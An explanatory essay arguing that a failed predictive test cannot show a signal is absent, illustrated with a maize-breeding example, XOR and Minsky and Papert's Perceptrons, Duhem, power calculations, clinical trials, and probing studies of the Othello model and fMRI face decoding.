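# Why a failed predictive test cannot show that a signal is absent

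## What a predictive test measures and how it can miss a signal

In a predictive test, researchers build a predictor of one quantity from others and score it on cases they did not use to build it. Plant scientists run such tests to learn whether gene activity in a leaf carries information about how the plant will grow, and sociologists run them to learn whether childhood records carry information about school grades at fifteen. If the predictions beat a simple guess, the information is there. It takes far more support to conclude that the information is absent when the predictions do not beat the guess, though many people draw that conclusion.

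Suppose a plant breeder has leaf samples from several hundred young maize plants, each with twenty readings of gene activity. The breeder wants to use these readings, the inputs, to predict the height of the full-grown plant, the target. A model is a rule that turns the twenty readings into a predicted height, and training adjusts the numbers in the rule until its predictions fit plants of known height. A flexible enough rule can fit those plants perfectly by memorising them, so the breeder keeps some plants out of training and counts only the score on these held-out data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Ben Recht, describes the split as an old practice. It became central to machine learning after researchers began to share ready-split datasets as benchmarks in the late 1980s.

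For each held-out plant the breeder takes the gap between predicted and actual height and squares it. The average of these squares is the mean squared error. On its own the figure means little, since it depends on the unit of measurement and on how much the plants vary. It needs a baseline, here the error that comes from ignoring the genes and predicting the average height every time. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R^2*, treat R² as a comparison of these two errors:

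R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model ÷ mean squared error of the baseline)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does exactly as well as always predicting the average. On held-out data, R² has no lower limit because a model can do worse than this baseline by any amount. A result is null when the model does no better than the baseline.

The inputs available to a model limit how accurate its predictions can be. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) explains this limit by considering all the people who share exactly the same inputs. A model has to give them all the same prediction, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the group's true average. The Bayes-optimal predictor gives the true average for every such group. It still makes errors because members of a group differ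 from one another, and no algorithm can remove those errors without new inputs. Hardt and Recht's textbook gives an example that counts wrong guesses instead of squared errors. The best way to guess the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell is to guess "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. This rule misclassifies many snails, but no other rule based only on rings does better.

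The signal is the baseline's error minus the error of the Bayes-optimal predictor, so it depends only on the inputs, the target and the population. The result of a predictive test also depends on which model was used, how it was trained and the limited number of cases it was trained on.

### Three losses between the signal and the score

The gain over the baseline that a test will show, on average, is the signal less three losses:

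observed gain = signal − approximation error − estimation error − optimisation error

Approximation error is how far the best model in the chosen class, the one the breeder would pick with unlimited data, falls short of the best possible predictor. Estimation error arises because the breeder has a finite sample, so the model that fits those plants best also fits some of their chance variation. Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best fit or gets stuck at a poor one. In the extreme case, training that halts before its first step may leave a model that predicts the average for every plant, whatever the inputs contain.

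*A Survey on Large-scale Machine Learning* (2020) defines the three terms as differences in expected error on new cases, so they add up exactly. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Bottou with observing that the third term lets the theory cover algorithms that find the best fit only approximately. Theorists often use a looser version. For example, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures optimisation error on the training cases and defines statistical error as the largest gap between training error and true error for any model in the class. Terms like these give an upper bound on the total loss, but adding them up does not recover the signal that a particular test missed.

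Suppose the breeder measures error in units that make the baseline's error 1.00, and the Bayes-optimal error is 0.90. The signal is then 0.10. Suppose also that much of this signal lies in how genes act in combination. A linear model multiplies each reading by a coefficient and adds up the results, so it misses most of these combined effects. The best possible linear model has an error of 0.96, so its approximation error is 0.06.

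The breeder has to estimate the twenty best coefficients from 500 training plants, and each estimate picks up a little noise. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof that, when inputs and noise follow normal distributions, fitting d coefficients to n cases by least squares adds σ²d/(n − d − 1) to the expected error, where σ² is the error that even the best coefficients leave. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, shows that an increase of about σ²d/n holds much more widely, including where the true relation is not linear. For the breeder this is 0.96 × 20/500, or about 0.04. Least squares has an exact solution, so optimisation error is zero. The breeder therefore reports an R² near 0.10 − 0.06 − 0.04 − 0 = 0.00, despite having made no mistake.

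A richer model can predict worse than the average even if it can express the entire signal. Suppose the breeder adds the product of every pair of readings, which makes 210 coefficients in all, and that this class of models can express the whole signal. With 500 plants, Mourtada's lower bound for least squares, σ²d/(n − d + 1), puts the added error at 0.65 or more. The bound holds for any distribution of the inputs. The richer model would need about 2,100 plants to predict as well as the average.

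| Predictor | Expected error, 500 training plants | Expected error, 10,000 training plants |
|---|---|---|
| Average height | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear, 20 coefficients | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Linear plus products, 210 coefficients | at least 1.55 | about 0.92 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An experienced analyst would beat the result in the third row by shrinking the coefficients towards zero or by choosing a few promising products in advance. But choosing well takes some prior knowledge of where the signal lies, and the breeder ran the test because they lacked that knowledge.

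The R² of 0.00 in the first null result is higher than it would be if the genes carried no information. In that case, the twenty useless coefficients would still add noise, and R² would be about −0.04. Training the same model on shuffled heights would reveal this difference, given enough held-out plants. This comparison is more sensitive, but it detects only the linear part of the signal and would still miss the 0.06 in gene combinations. Most people instead test whether R² is above zero, meaning whether the model predicts better than the average does, and Hawinkel and colleagues provide a standard error for it. A model can fail this test even when its inputs contain a lot of information.

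### Exclusive or, and the reception of *Perceptrons*

Approximation error can hide an entire signal. Suppose two fair coin tosses each give a bit, 0 or 1, and the target is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. The two bits determine the target, so the Bayes-optimal error is zero. The baseline always predicts one half and has an error of 0.25, so the signal is the full 0.25.

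Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. A linear model cannot predict it from the two bits. Whether either bit is 0 or 1, the target is still 1 half the time, so the best linear model gives both bits a coefficient of zero and always predicts one half. Its R² is zero, and more data will not raise it. If the product of the two bits is added as a third input, R² rises to 1, because the target always equals the first bit plus the second bit minus twice the product. The product holds no information that the two bits lacked, so the signal was just as large when R² was zero.

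Even here, the test's result depends on how it is scored. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) represents the four combinations as the corners of a square. The corners with target 1 lie on one diagonal and those with target 0 lie on the other, so no straight line separates them. A line can still get three corners right, for instance by answering 1 whenever at least one bit is 1. An analyst who searched for the best line and counted correct answers would report 75 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 50 percent.

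Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, drew lines of this sort. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a single such unit cannot compute XOR. They proved related limits for parity (whether the number of active inputs is odd or even) and for recognising whether a figure is connected. These theorems are correct but apply only to machines of a restricted form, and networks with an extra layer can compute XOR. Minsky and Papert also judged, without proof, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be fruitless.

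Accounts differ on how the book affected the field. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the dominant story is that it curbed enthusiasm for perceptrons and the multilayer networks that grew out of them. Bottou (2017), in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)*, writes that it "supposedly" extinguished perceptron research. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1988 that progress had already nearly stopped for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official reading, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, gained its standing because symbolic AI, a rival programme built on logic and explicit rules, was establishing itself with its own funding and authority. Meanwhile, some pattern recognition practitioners added XOR to their inputs and kept using linear methods.

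### Why a success proves more than a failure

No predictor has a lower expected error than the Bayes-optimal one, so the sum of the three losses is never negative. (Optimisation error alone can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes keeps a model from fitting noise.) The signal is therefore at least as large as the expected gain of any model. If a model has a true gain of 0.05, the signal is at least 0.05, even if the model is crude and poorly trained. A true gain of zero shows only that the signal is zero or more, which was already known before the test.

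Prediction is possible if even one predictor works, so showing that it is impossible would require ruling out every predictor. A failed test rules out only one combination of model, data and training.

A success can be spurious for two reasons. It may be luck. With 1,000 held-out plants, the breeder's R² would vary by roughly 0.02 through chance alone, and a team that tries fifty models and reports the best will find a gain somewhere. Or the answers may have leaked into the training. Kapoor (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, describes leakage as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in applied machine learning. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists common routes, including duplicate samples on both sides of the split and the same individuals in the training and test sets. It also cites a review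 by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. Published successes therefore deserve some suspicion, but a sceptic can check them by collecting fresh held-out cases and tracing where each input came from. No check this definite can settle a failure, because there is always another model to try.

### Recht's "unpredictability arguments"

In *The Unpredictability Conundrum*, Recht (2025) observes that the best-known papers in machine learning claim that some Y is predictable from some X and offer a method to demonstrate it. He calls arguments that Y cannot be predicted from X "unpredictability arguments" and asks whether they ever provide useful evidence.

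He doubts the theoretical arguments because a theorem holds only under its assumptions, and practitioners are free to change them. For example, he notes that linear perceptrons cannot compute XOR, but a network with a second layer can, and so can a linear model with XOR added to its inputs. He treats Minsky and Papert's theoretical argument as the exception that did stop people, in his view because hardly anyone understood it. The textbook he wrote with Hardt tells that history more cautiously. He also doubts experimental arguments. If a paper reports that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, predicted Y badly under some procedure, anyone can reply that the procedure was arbitrary, that the baseline was unfair, that the failure was a "skill issue", or that there were other settings left to try.

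Poor results in a prediction competition can have several explanations, even though they look like stronger evidence because many teams try different methods on the same data. Recht considers the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers predicted life outcomes only slightly better than a simple benchmark model did. The outcomes may be unpredictable from those data, but it may also be that too many entries were missing or that the targets were poor measures of what they stood for. Recht does not think the competition shows which explanation is right.

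Recht goes too far on theory. Changing the rules gets around a theorem about a class of models, as adding the product of two bits gets around the theorem about lines, but not a result about the inputs and the target themselves. If Y is a coin toss unconnected to X, no program will predict it from X better than chance, but it is hard to know that a real Y is like that. Recht's practitioners also use one name for two different changes. Adding a product of existing inputs helps a weak model use a signal that was already there, while adding a new measurement changes the signal and therefore the question. Yan and Rahal (2024) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that statements about predictability depend on the information used, and that an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of information may be easy to predict from another. They add that researchers cannot know when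 they have removed all the removable error.

Recht offers no solution and ends by asking readers what compelling evidence of impossibility would look like. Any answer has to consider the test as well as its result, particularly the test's power, which is the probability that it would have detected a signal of a stated kind and strength if one had been there. The breeder's linear model, tested on 1,000 held-out plants at the usual 5 percent significance level, had roughly a one in ten chance of producing an R² significantly above zero.

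## Four combinations of signal and test, and what a failure says about each

The maize breeder with the null result faces two unknowns. The genes may or may not carry a signal about height, and the test may or may not be adequate, meaning that it has high power for the kind and strength of signal in question. Suppose for the moment that an adequate test always finds a signal, that an inadequate one never does, and that false positives never happen. The combinations then work out like this:

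| | Adequate test | Inadequate test |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal present** | Success | Failure |
| **Signal absent** | Failure | Failure |

A test succeeds only when the signal is present and the test is adequate, so a success establishes both. A failure can arise from any of the other three combinations, and the signal is present in one of them. The odds against a signal after a failure are two to one only if those three combinations are equally likely. If the test is almost certainly inadequate, nearly all the probability lies in the right-hand column, where the breeder would have seen a failure whatever the genes contained.

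People who take a failed test as proof of absence reason roughly as follows:

1. If there is a signal and the test is adequate, the test will succeed.
2. The test failed.
3. Therefore there is no signal.

The conclusion does not follow from the first two lines, which establish only that the signal was absent, the test was inadequate, or both. "No signal" follows only if the test was adequate, and the failure does not support that premise. The breeder needs separate evidence for it, such as a measurement of the test's power, which is hard to get for a signal nobody has seen. The missing premise is easy to overlook because people usually trust the tests they choose.

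### Duhem on failed predictions

Physicists met this problem long before machine learning. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Pierre Duhem argues that nobody can test a physical hypothesis in isolation. A prediction depends on the hypothesis and many other assumptions, including some about how the instruments work. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

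One of Duhem's examples is a null result. Franz Neumann had assumed that polarised light, whose waves vibrate in a single direction, vibrates parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a suitably polarised beam should form alternating dark and light bands where it met its own reflection. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann could still be right if intensity depended on potential energy instead. Duhem held that Wiener could be only as confident in his conclusion as he was in everything else he had assumed.

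Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a problem from the symptoms of the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. The breeder is in between. They can send some leaves to a second laboratory and check the software line by line, but they cannot check separately whether the test is adequate, because that depends on what the signal looks like.

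### How far one failure lowers the probability

A failed test does not rule out a signal, but it may make one less likely. Suppose the breeder assigns a probability of 1/2 to the signal being present and 1/2 to the test being adequate, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 1/4. A failure rules out the combination of a signal and an adequate test, which raises the other three to 1/3 each. Only one of those three includes a signal, and only one includes an adequate test, so both probabilities fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

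With other starting probabilities, the failure lowers confidence in the signal and in the test by unequal amounts. A colleague who was 90 percent sure of the signal and gave the test a 50 percent chance of being adequate should lower those figures to 82 percent and 9 percent. A sceptic who gave the signal 10 percent and the test the same 50 percent should lower the signal to 5 percent and keep nearly the same confidence in the test, at 47 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same failure. The arithmetic therefore does not solve Duhem's problem, because the answer depends on the probabilities each person started with.

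Real tests are rarely perfect or useless. Let p be the probability of a signal before the test, w the power of the test and a its false-positive rate, the probability of a success when there is no signal. The test can fail with a signal present, which has probability (1 − w)p, or with no signal, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − p). After a failure, the probability of a signal is the first as a share of the two together:

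P(signal | failure) = (1 − w)p ÷ [(1 − w)p + (1 − a)(1 − p)]

If the breeder is unsure whether the test is adequate, w is an average over the possibilities. In the symmetric example, w is 0.5, and with a = 0 the formula again gives 1/3. The table below assumes a 50 percent prior probability of a signal and the customary 5 percent false-positive rate.

| Power of the test | Probability of a signal after a failure | Probability of a signal after a success |
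|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 95% |

The breeder's linear model had power of roughly 0.1, so its failure should lower an open-minded person's probability of a signal from 50 percent to 49. A failure at power 0.9 would lower it to less than 10 percent, and many people would reasonably act on that. A success on a weak test can still be informative. At power 0.3, a success raises the probability from 50 percent to 86, while a failure lowers it only to 42. These figures assume a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and leaked answers or a choice among fifty models can push that rate far higher.

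### Absence of evidence

If "show" means "prove", a failed test with power below 1 cannot show that the signal is absent. The failure is still evidence of absence whenever the test's power exceeds its false-positive rate. People use the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to mean either that a failed test is not proof of absence or that it is no evidence of absence, and the two claims are easy to confuse.

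The slogan *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* is the title of a well-known note for doctors by Altman and Bland (1995), who object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments. They cite a trial comparing the drug octreotide with injections into the veins for patients with a kind of internal bleeding. A reported calculation had suggested 1,800 patients, but the researchers enrolled 100. They had a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the difference they thought worth finding was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

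At the usual significance level, 5 percent is also the chance of a significant result when there is no difference at all. This is the case in the first row of the table, where a failure leaves the probability unchanged. The slogan is therefore fully true for the difference those researchers had in mind. Many other trials were also too small. Altman and Bland report a review of 71 trials from the late 1970s without significant results, of which only 30 percent were large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting even a 50 percent difference in effectiveness.

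Their other main example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and similar treatments given after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials found a statistically significant benefit, but the pooled results showed 22 percent lower mortality. Altman and Bland say that the lack of significance in most of the trials long delayed recognition of the drug's value. Yet even the count of five significant trials favoured the drug. If the treatment had done nothing, and each trial had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, five or more of the 24 would have been significant less than 1 percent of the time. Counting the other nineteen trials as votes against the drug would have missed this.

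In 2009 the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" by asking how probable an observation is under each of two rival hypotheses. His central example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. If finding such a fossil is more probable when the species share an ancestor, then failing to find one is more probable when they do not, so the failure counts against common ancestry. It may count for very little, because few animals leave fossils and people have found only a fraction of those. Sober's analysis separates whether a failure is evidence from how strong that evidence is. The slogan seems plausible because of cases where the evidence is very weak.

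Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* opposes the view that absence counts as evidence only when researchers would highly expect to find something. Scientists who study the deep past can seldom expect to find any particular trace, yet they argue from missing ones. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating the related assumptions. The formula above requires only that a find be more likely with a signal than without one. Brewer's suggestion is still good advice for the breeder, who has learned almost nothing about the genes from the failure but has a reason to examine the model.

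Calculating the probability of a signal after a failed test requires a prior probability, which many statisticians do not want to use. Mayo (2026), in *Severe Testing*, offers a standard that does not require one. Under this standard, data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it as false if it were false. Mayo calls this probability the severity of the test, and it depends on the claim as well as the data.

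The breeder's R² was 0.00, and with 1,000 held-out plants it would vary by roughly 0.02 through chance. This is good evidence that the trained model's true gain is less than 0.05. If the true gain were 0.05, R² would have come out above 0.00 about 99 percent of the time, so the claim has passed a severe test. The result is poor evidence that the signal in the genes is below 0.10, because the signal in the example was exactly 0.10 and this test would still give an R² of zero or less about half the time.

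Mayo also warns against treating data as good evidence for a hypothesis just because a rival fits them much worse. A white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it does little to show that 90 percent of them are white. Similarly, a null result from a linear model can make "no signal" look far better than "a strong linear signal", but this comparison leaves out signals that lie in combinations of genes.

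### Repeated failures and shared defects

Many claims that a signal is absent rest on a long list of failed tests. The list is weaker evidence if the tests could all have failed for the same reason.

Suppose five teams test the maize genes. Each test has power 0.5, none gives false positives, and the tests miss signals independently of one another. If there is a signal, the chance that all five miss it is 1/32. Starting from 50 percent, five failures lower the probability of a signal to 1/33, or about 3 percent. Together, the five weak tests give strong evidence against a signal.

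Now suppose that all five teams use linear models. Suppose also that any signal has a 50 percent chance of lying entirely in combinations of genes, where no linear model can find it, and that otherwise every team finds it. Each test still has power 0.5 on its own. But if one team misses the signal, they all do, so five failures are as likely as one, and the probability of a signal stays at 1/3.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. In the last column of the next table, the tests have a 10 percent chance of sharing a defect. If they don't share one, they are independent and each has a power of 0.5.

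| Failures in a row | Independent tests | One shared defect, probability 0.5 | Shared defect, probability 0.1, plus independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% | 11% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 33% | 9% |

If p is the probability before testing that the signal is present, and c is the probability that the tests share a defect, repeated failures cannot lower the signal's probability below cp ÷ (cp + 1 − p). With p at 50 percent, even a 10 percent chance of a shared defect keeps that probability at 9 percent or more. After the first few failures, a test that removes the possible shared defect is more informative than another dozen of the same kind.

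Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, study this question with a formal model in which a source of evidence is either reliable or not. Earlier work by Bovens and Hartmann treated an unreliable source as a randomiser, so two reports from the same faulty source could easily disagree. Claveau and Grenier find this odd and give a faulty source a fixed bias towards one answer, whatever the truth. Their version suits predictive tests better, since a linear model given only the two bits of an XOR problem fails systematically. They prove that two positive reports confirm a hypothesis more strongly when the sources can go wrong independently than when they share their reliability. The calculations above apply the same idea to failures.

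In practice, tests often share some of their possible defects. Claveau (2013) gives the example of OPERA and ICARUS, two physics experiments that could both test whether neutrinos travel faster than light. They used the same neutrino beam from CERN, so a problem with the beam could have affected both results. But they had different detectors, and a fault in one would not have affected the other. Similarly, the hundreds of entrants in the Fragile Families Challenge chose their own methods, which makes a mistake in any one method less of a worry, but a flaw in the common dataset would have limited the accuracy of every entry.

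Testing more varied things does not always help. Claveau and Grenier prove that two positive reports on different consequences of a hypothesis can support it less than two reports on the same consequence, because agreement may also point to a biased source. Varied failures can have a similar effect. Suppose the breeder runs one piece of software on five traits, including height. Each trait has an independent 50 percent chance of being predictable from the genes, and the software has a 50 percent chance of being broken, in which case it never finds anything. After a failure on height alone, the probability of a height signal is 33 percent. If the software then fails on the other four traits too, it is about 97 percent likely to be broken, so its failure on height counts for less and the probability of a height signal rises to 48 percent.

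### Does this protect every claimed signal from refutation?

If a failure can always be due to the test, anyone who believes in a signal can seemingly keep believing in it indefinitely, because a bigger model, more data or better measurements might still reveal it.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, make this complaint about a prominent idea in AI, that the abilities of models grow with the computation used to train them. They separate two versions. The weak version is that a model's error on held-out data falls as training computation increases, following a power law. Researchers could refute it by finding that the error stops falling. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result can refute this version, because its supporters do not name in advance which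 abilities will appear or when. If a model lacks an ability, they can still say that a larger one may have it.

They are right about the strong version as they state it. Their weak version is not quite as easy to refute as they suggest, since a defender could blame a flattening curve on poor data or badly chosen training settings. But the curve commits the defender to numbers, so others can check that excuse by changing the data or the settings. The weak version also covers less than many people want to know. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that researchers still disagree about whether results from small models can predict larger models' performance on particular tasks.

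Evidence can still count against claims of a hidden signal. A claim can become very improbable without being contradicted, as the five independent failures showed. A defender who keeps the probability at one third after twenty failures has to say that the tests share a defect, and has to have thought that defect 50 percent likely from the start. Others can fairly ask what the defect is. Once the defender names it, someone can build a test without it, and if that test also fails, the defender needs a new excuse that covers all the earlier failures too. A stubborn enough believer can keep this up, but only by starting with extreme probabilities that other people have no reason to share.

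A failed test gives no reason to believe in a signal, even if it does not rule the signal out. In the symmetric example, the failure made the signal less likely. Someone who wants the breeder to pay for another 10,000 plants should have an argument for the signal that does not depend on the weakness of the first test.

Who should carry this burden depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. They are much less comfortable when officials cite a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing about a possible danger to public health. Their examples in 1995 included the possible spread of BSE, or "mad cow disease", from cattle and a theory that antimony in cot mattresses caused infant deaths. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people, while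 an expert inquiry later rejected the mattress theory. The lack of clear evidence in 1995 did not show which danger was real.

The most useful reply is to make the claim narrower. The claim that these genes carry some information about height is very hard to refute. The breeder could instead claim that a linear model trained on 10,000 plants will reach an R² of at least 0.04. A test on another 10,000 held-out plants would almost never miss a gain of that size, so if the model fell short, the breeder could reasonably drop that claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly think AI researchers should predict exact abilities before training larger models and register their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance.

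Narrow claims can also make things easier to find. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, hafnium, when they had only the claim that it existed, which gave them little idea where to look. Niels Bohr then worked out some of its properties from his theory of the atom, and chemists used his predictions to find it in zirconium ores. But the breeder's narrow claim covers only what a linear model can use, so even a decisive failure would leave open whether the genes predict height in combination.

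## Models too weak to use the signal

A linear model can capture only 0.04 of the 0.10 signal in the maize genes, however many plants the breeder measures. A breeder who wants to pick seedlings with a linear formula needs to know about the 0.04, but one who wants to know whether the genes carry information about height needs to know about the 0.10. A failed test of linear models is evidence mostly about the smaller number, but people often use it to judge the larger one.

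### Information that a class of models can use

Mutual information, a measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It assumes that whoever reads X has unlimited ability to interpret it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for readers with limits, which they call predictive V-information. V is a chosen class of models, each of which turns an input into probabilities for the possible outcomes. A model's loss on one case is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that models in V can reach when they see X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach without it. The V-information is the difference:

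I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear models with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, Xu and colleagues show that V-information equals the best R² a linear model can reach, multiplied by the variance of the target. In the breeder's units the variance is 1, so the V-information is 0.04, which is the signal minus the approximation error.

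Mutual information is zero only when X and Y are independent, but V-information can be zero even when X determines Y completely. For example, two fair coin tosses carry one bit of mutual information about their exclusive or, and linear models can use none of it. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. The messages are almost useless to a reader who can't.

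Decrypting the messages raises their V-information but not their mutual information with the plans, which no processing of X can raise. In this sense, computation creates usable information, which is also why deep networks help with recognising photographs. The pixels already contain all the photograph's information about its subject, but a linear model can use very little of it until a network has turned the pixels into better features.

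Widening V never raises the lowest loss that its models can reach, but it can make V-information harder to estimate from a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of that estimate, and the bound gets looser as V gets richer. The breeder ran into this problem when the model with 210 coefficients predicted worse than the average did. A null result for a narrow class is easier to establish, but it applies to fewer models.

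### Probing and the Othello board

Researchers now run many tests of this kind on a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They train a small model, called a probe, to read some property from the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations may contain a lot of information about a property but little usable information, because they hold it in a highly nonlinear form. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello.

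In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on 20 million Othello games, each written as a list of moves. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet only 0.01 percent of its top predictions were illegal moves. To find out whether it kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled more than 20 percent of squares at every layer. Probes with one hidden layer, which can express nonlinear relations, reduced the error to 1.7 percent. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes' error stayed above 25 percent, so their success depended on what the network had learned.

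The linear probes did little better than chance at identifying the colour of the discs. Always guessing "empty" gave an error of 47 percent, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would have an error of about 23 percent. The best linear probe had an error of 20 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

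Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes could predict these labels almost perfectly.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
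|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Its colour is therefore the exclusive or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute even if it can read both parts separately. Nanda and colleagues recovered the information without a larger probe or different activations by training the probe to predict "mine" or "yours", the form in which the network held it. Nobody could have identified that form from the 20 percent error alone.

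A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so both teams changed the activations to see whether the network's predictions changed. When Nanda and colleagues shifted the activations in the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.7 without the shift.

Mutual information would not have helped here, because the list of moves determines the board, so the input already contains complete information about it. The researchers wanted to know how much of that information a simple reader could get from the activations, which depends on the reader. Later work suggests that the finding was not limited to one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and reported up to 99 percent accuracy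 in matching their internal features to the board without labelled examples.

### Faces that a brain scan missed

Neuroscientists use a similar method on the brain. They use functional MRI to track blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons, and then train a classifier to tell from the pattern across blocks what the subject is looking at. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*, compared this kind of decoding with recordings from single neurons in the macaque face patches, brain regions that handle face recognition.

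Both methods revealed which way a face was pointing. The scans gave no usable information about whose face it was, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain carried that information very strongly. In one patch, AL, the neurons encoded both viewpoint and identity, but the scan decoder found only viewpoint. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao attribute this to the weak clustering of neurons that respond to the same identity. Most blocks therefore contain a mixture of neurons, and their differences largely average out.

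This may not be a case of a weak model. The averaging may have removed every trace of identity from the scan data, in which case no classifier could have found it. If a trace survived, a better classifier or more scanning might have revealed it. The scans alone cannot show which is true, and without the electrodes nobody would have known there was an identity signal to find. A researcher with only the scans might even have felt reassured by the success with viewpoint, since it showed that the scanner and the classifier were working, even though they had little power to detect identity.

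*Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports that two famous faces could be told apart in a human study using scans of a face-selective region of the brain. This success is compatible with the failure to decode identity, because the two studies used different species, faces and scanning methods. Together, they show that a failure with one arrangement of neurons and one scanner establishes little about brain scans in general.

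### Control tasks and shortcuts

A stronger model can find a signal that a weak one misses, but its success can be misleading too. If a network's activations preserve everything in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, even if the network did none of the processing that the task requires.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

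| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech equally well, but the large nonlinear probe could do almost as well on a nonsense task. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to ten units removed much of its ability to memorise but barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most common way of limiting such probes, did not reliably help.

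Low selectivity does not prove that the probe learned the task by itself, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that got 74 percent on a control task of this kind, even though other evidence in the paper suggested that it learned the least by itself of the probes tested. The paper questions the assumption that random labels exclude any help from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's own results also give some reason to doubt it. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate but less selective than those on its second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which.

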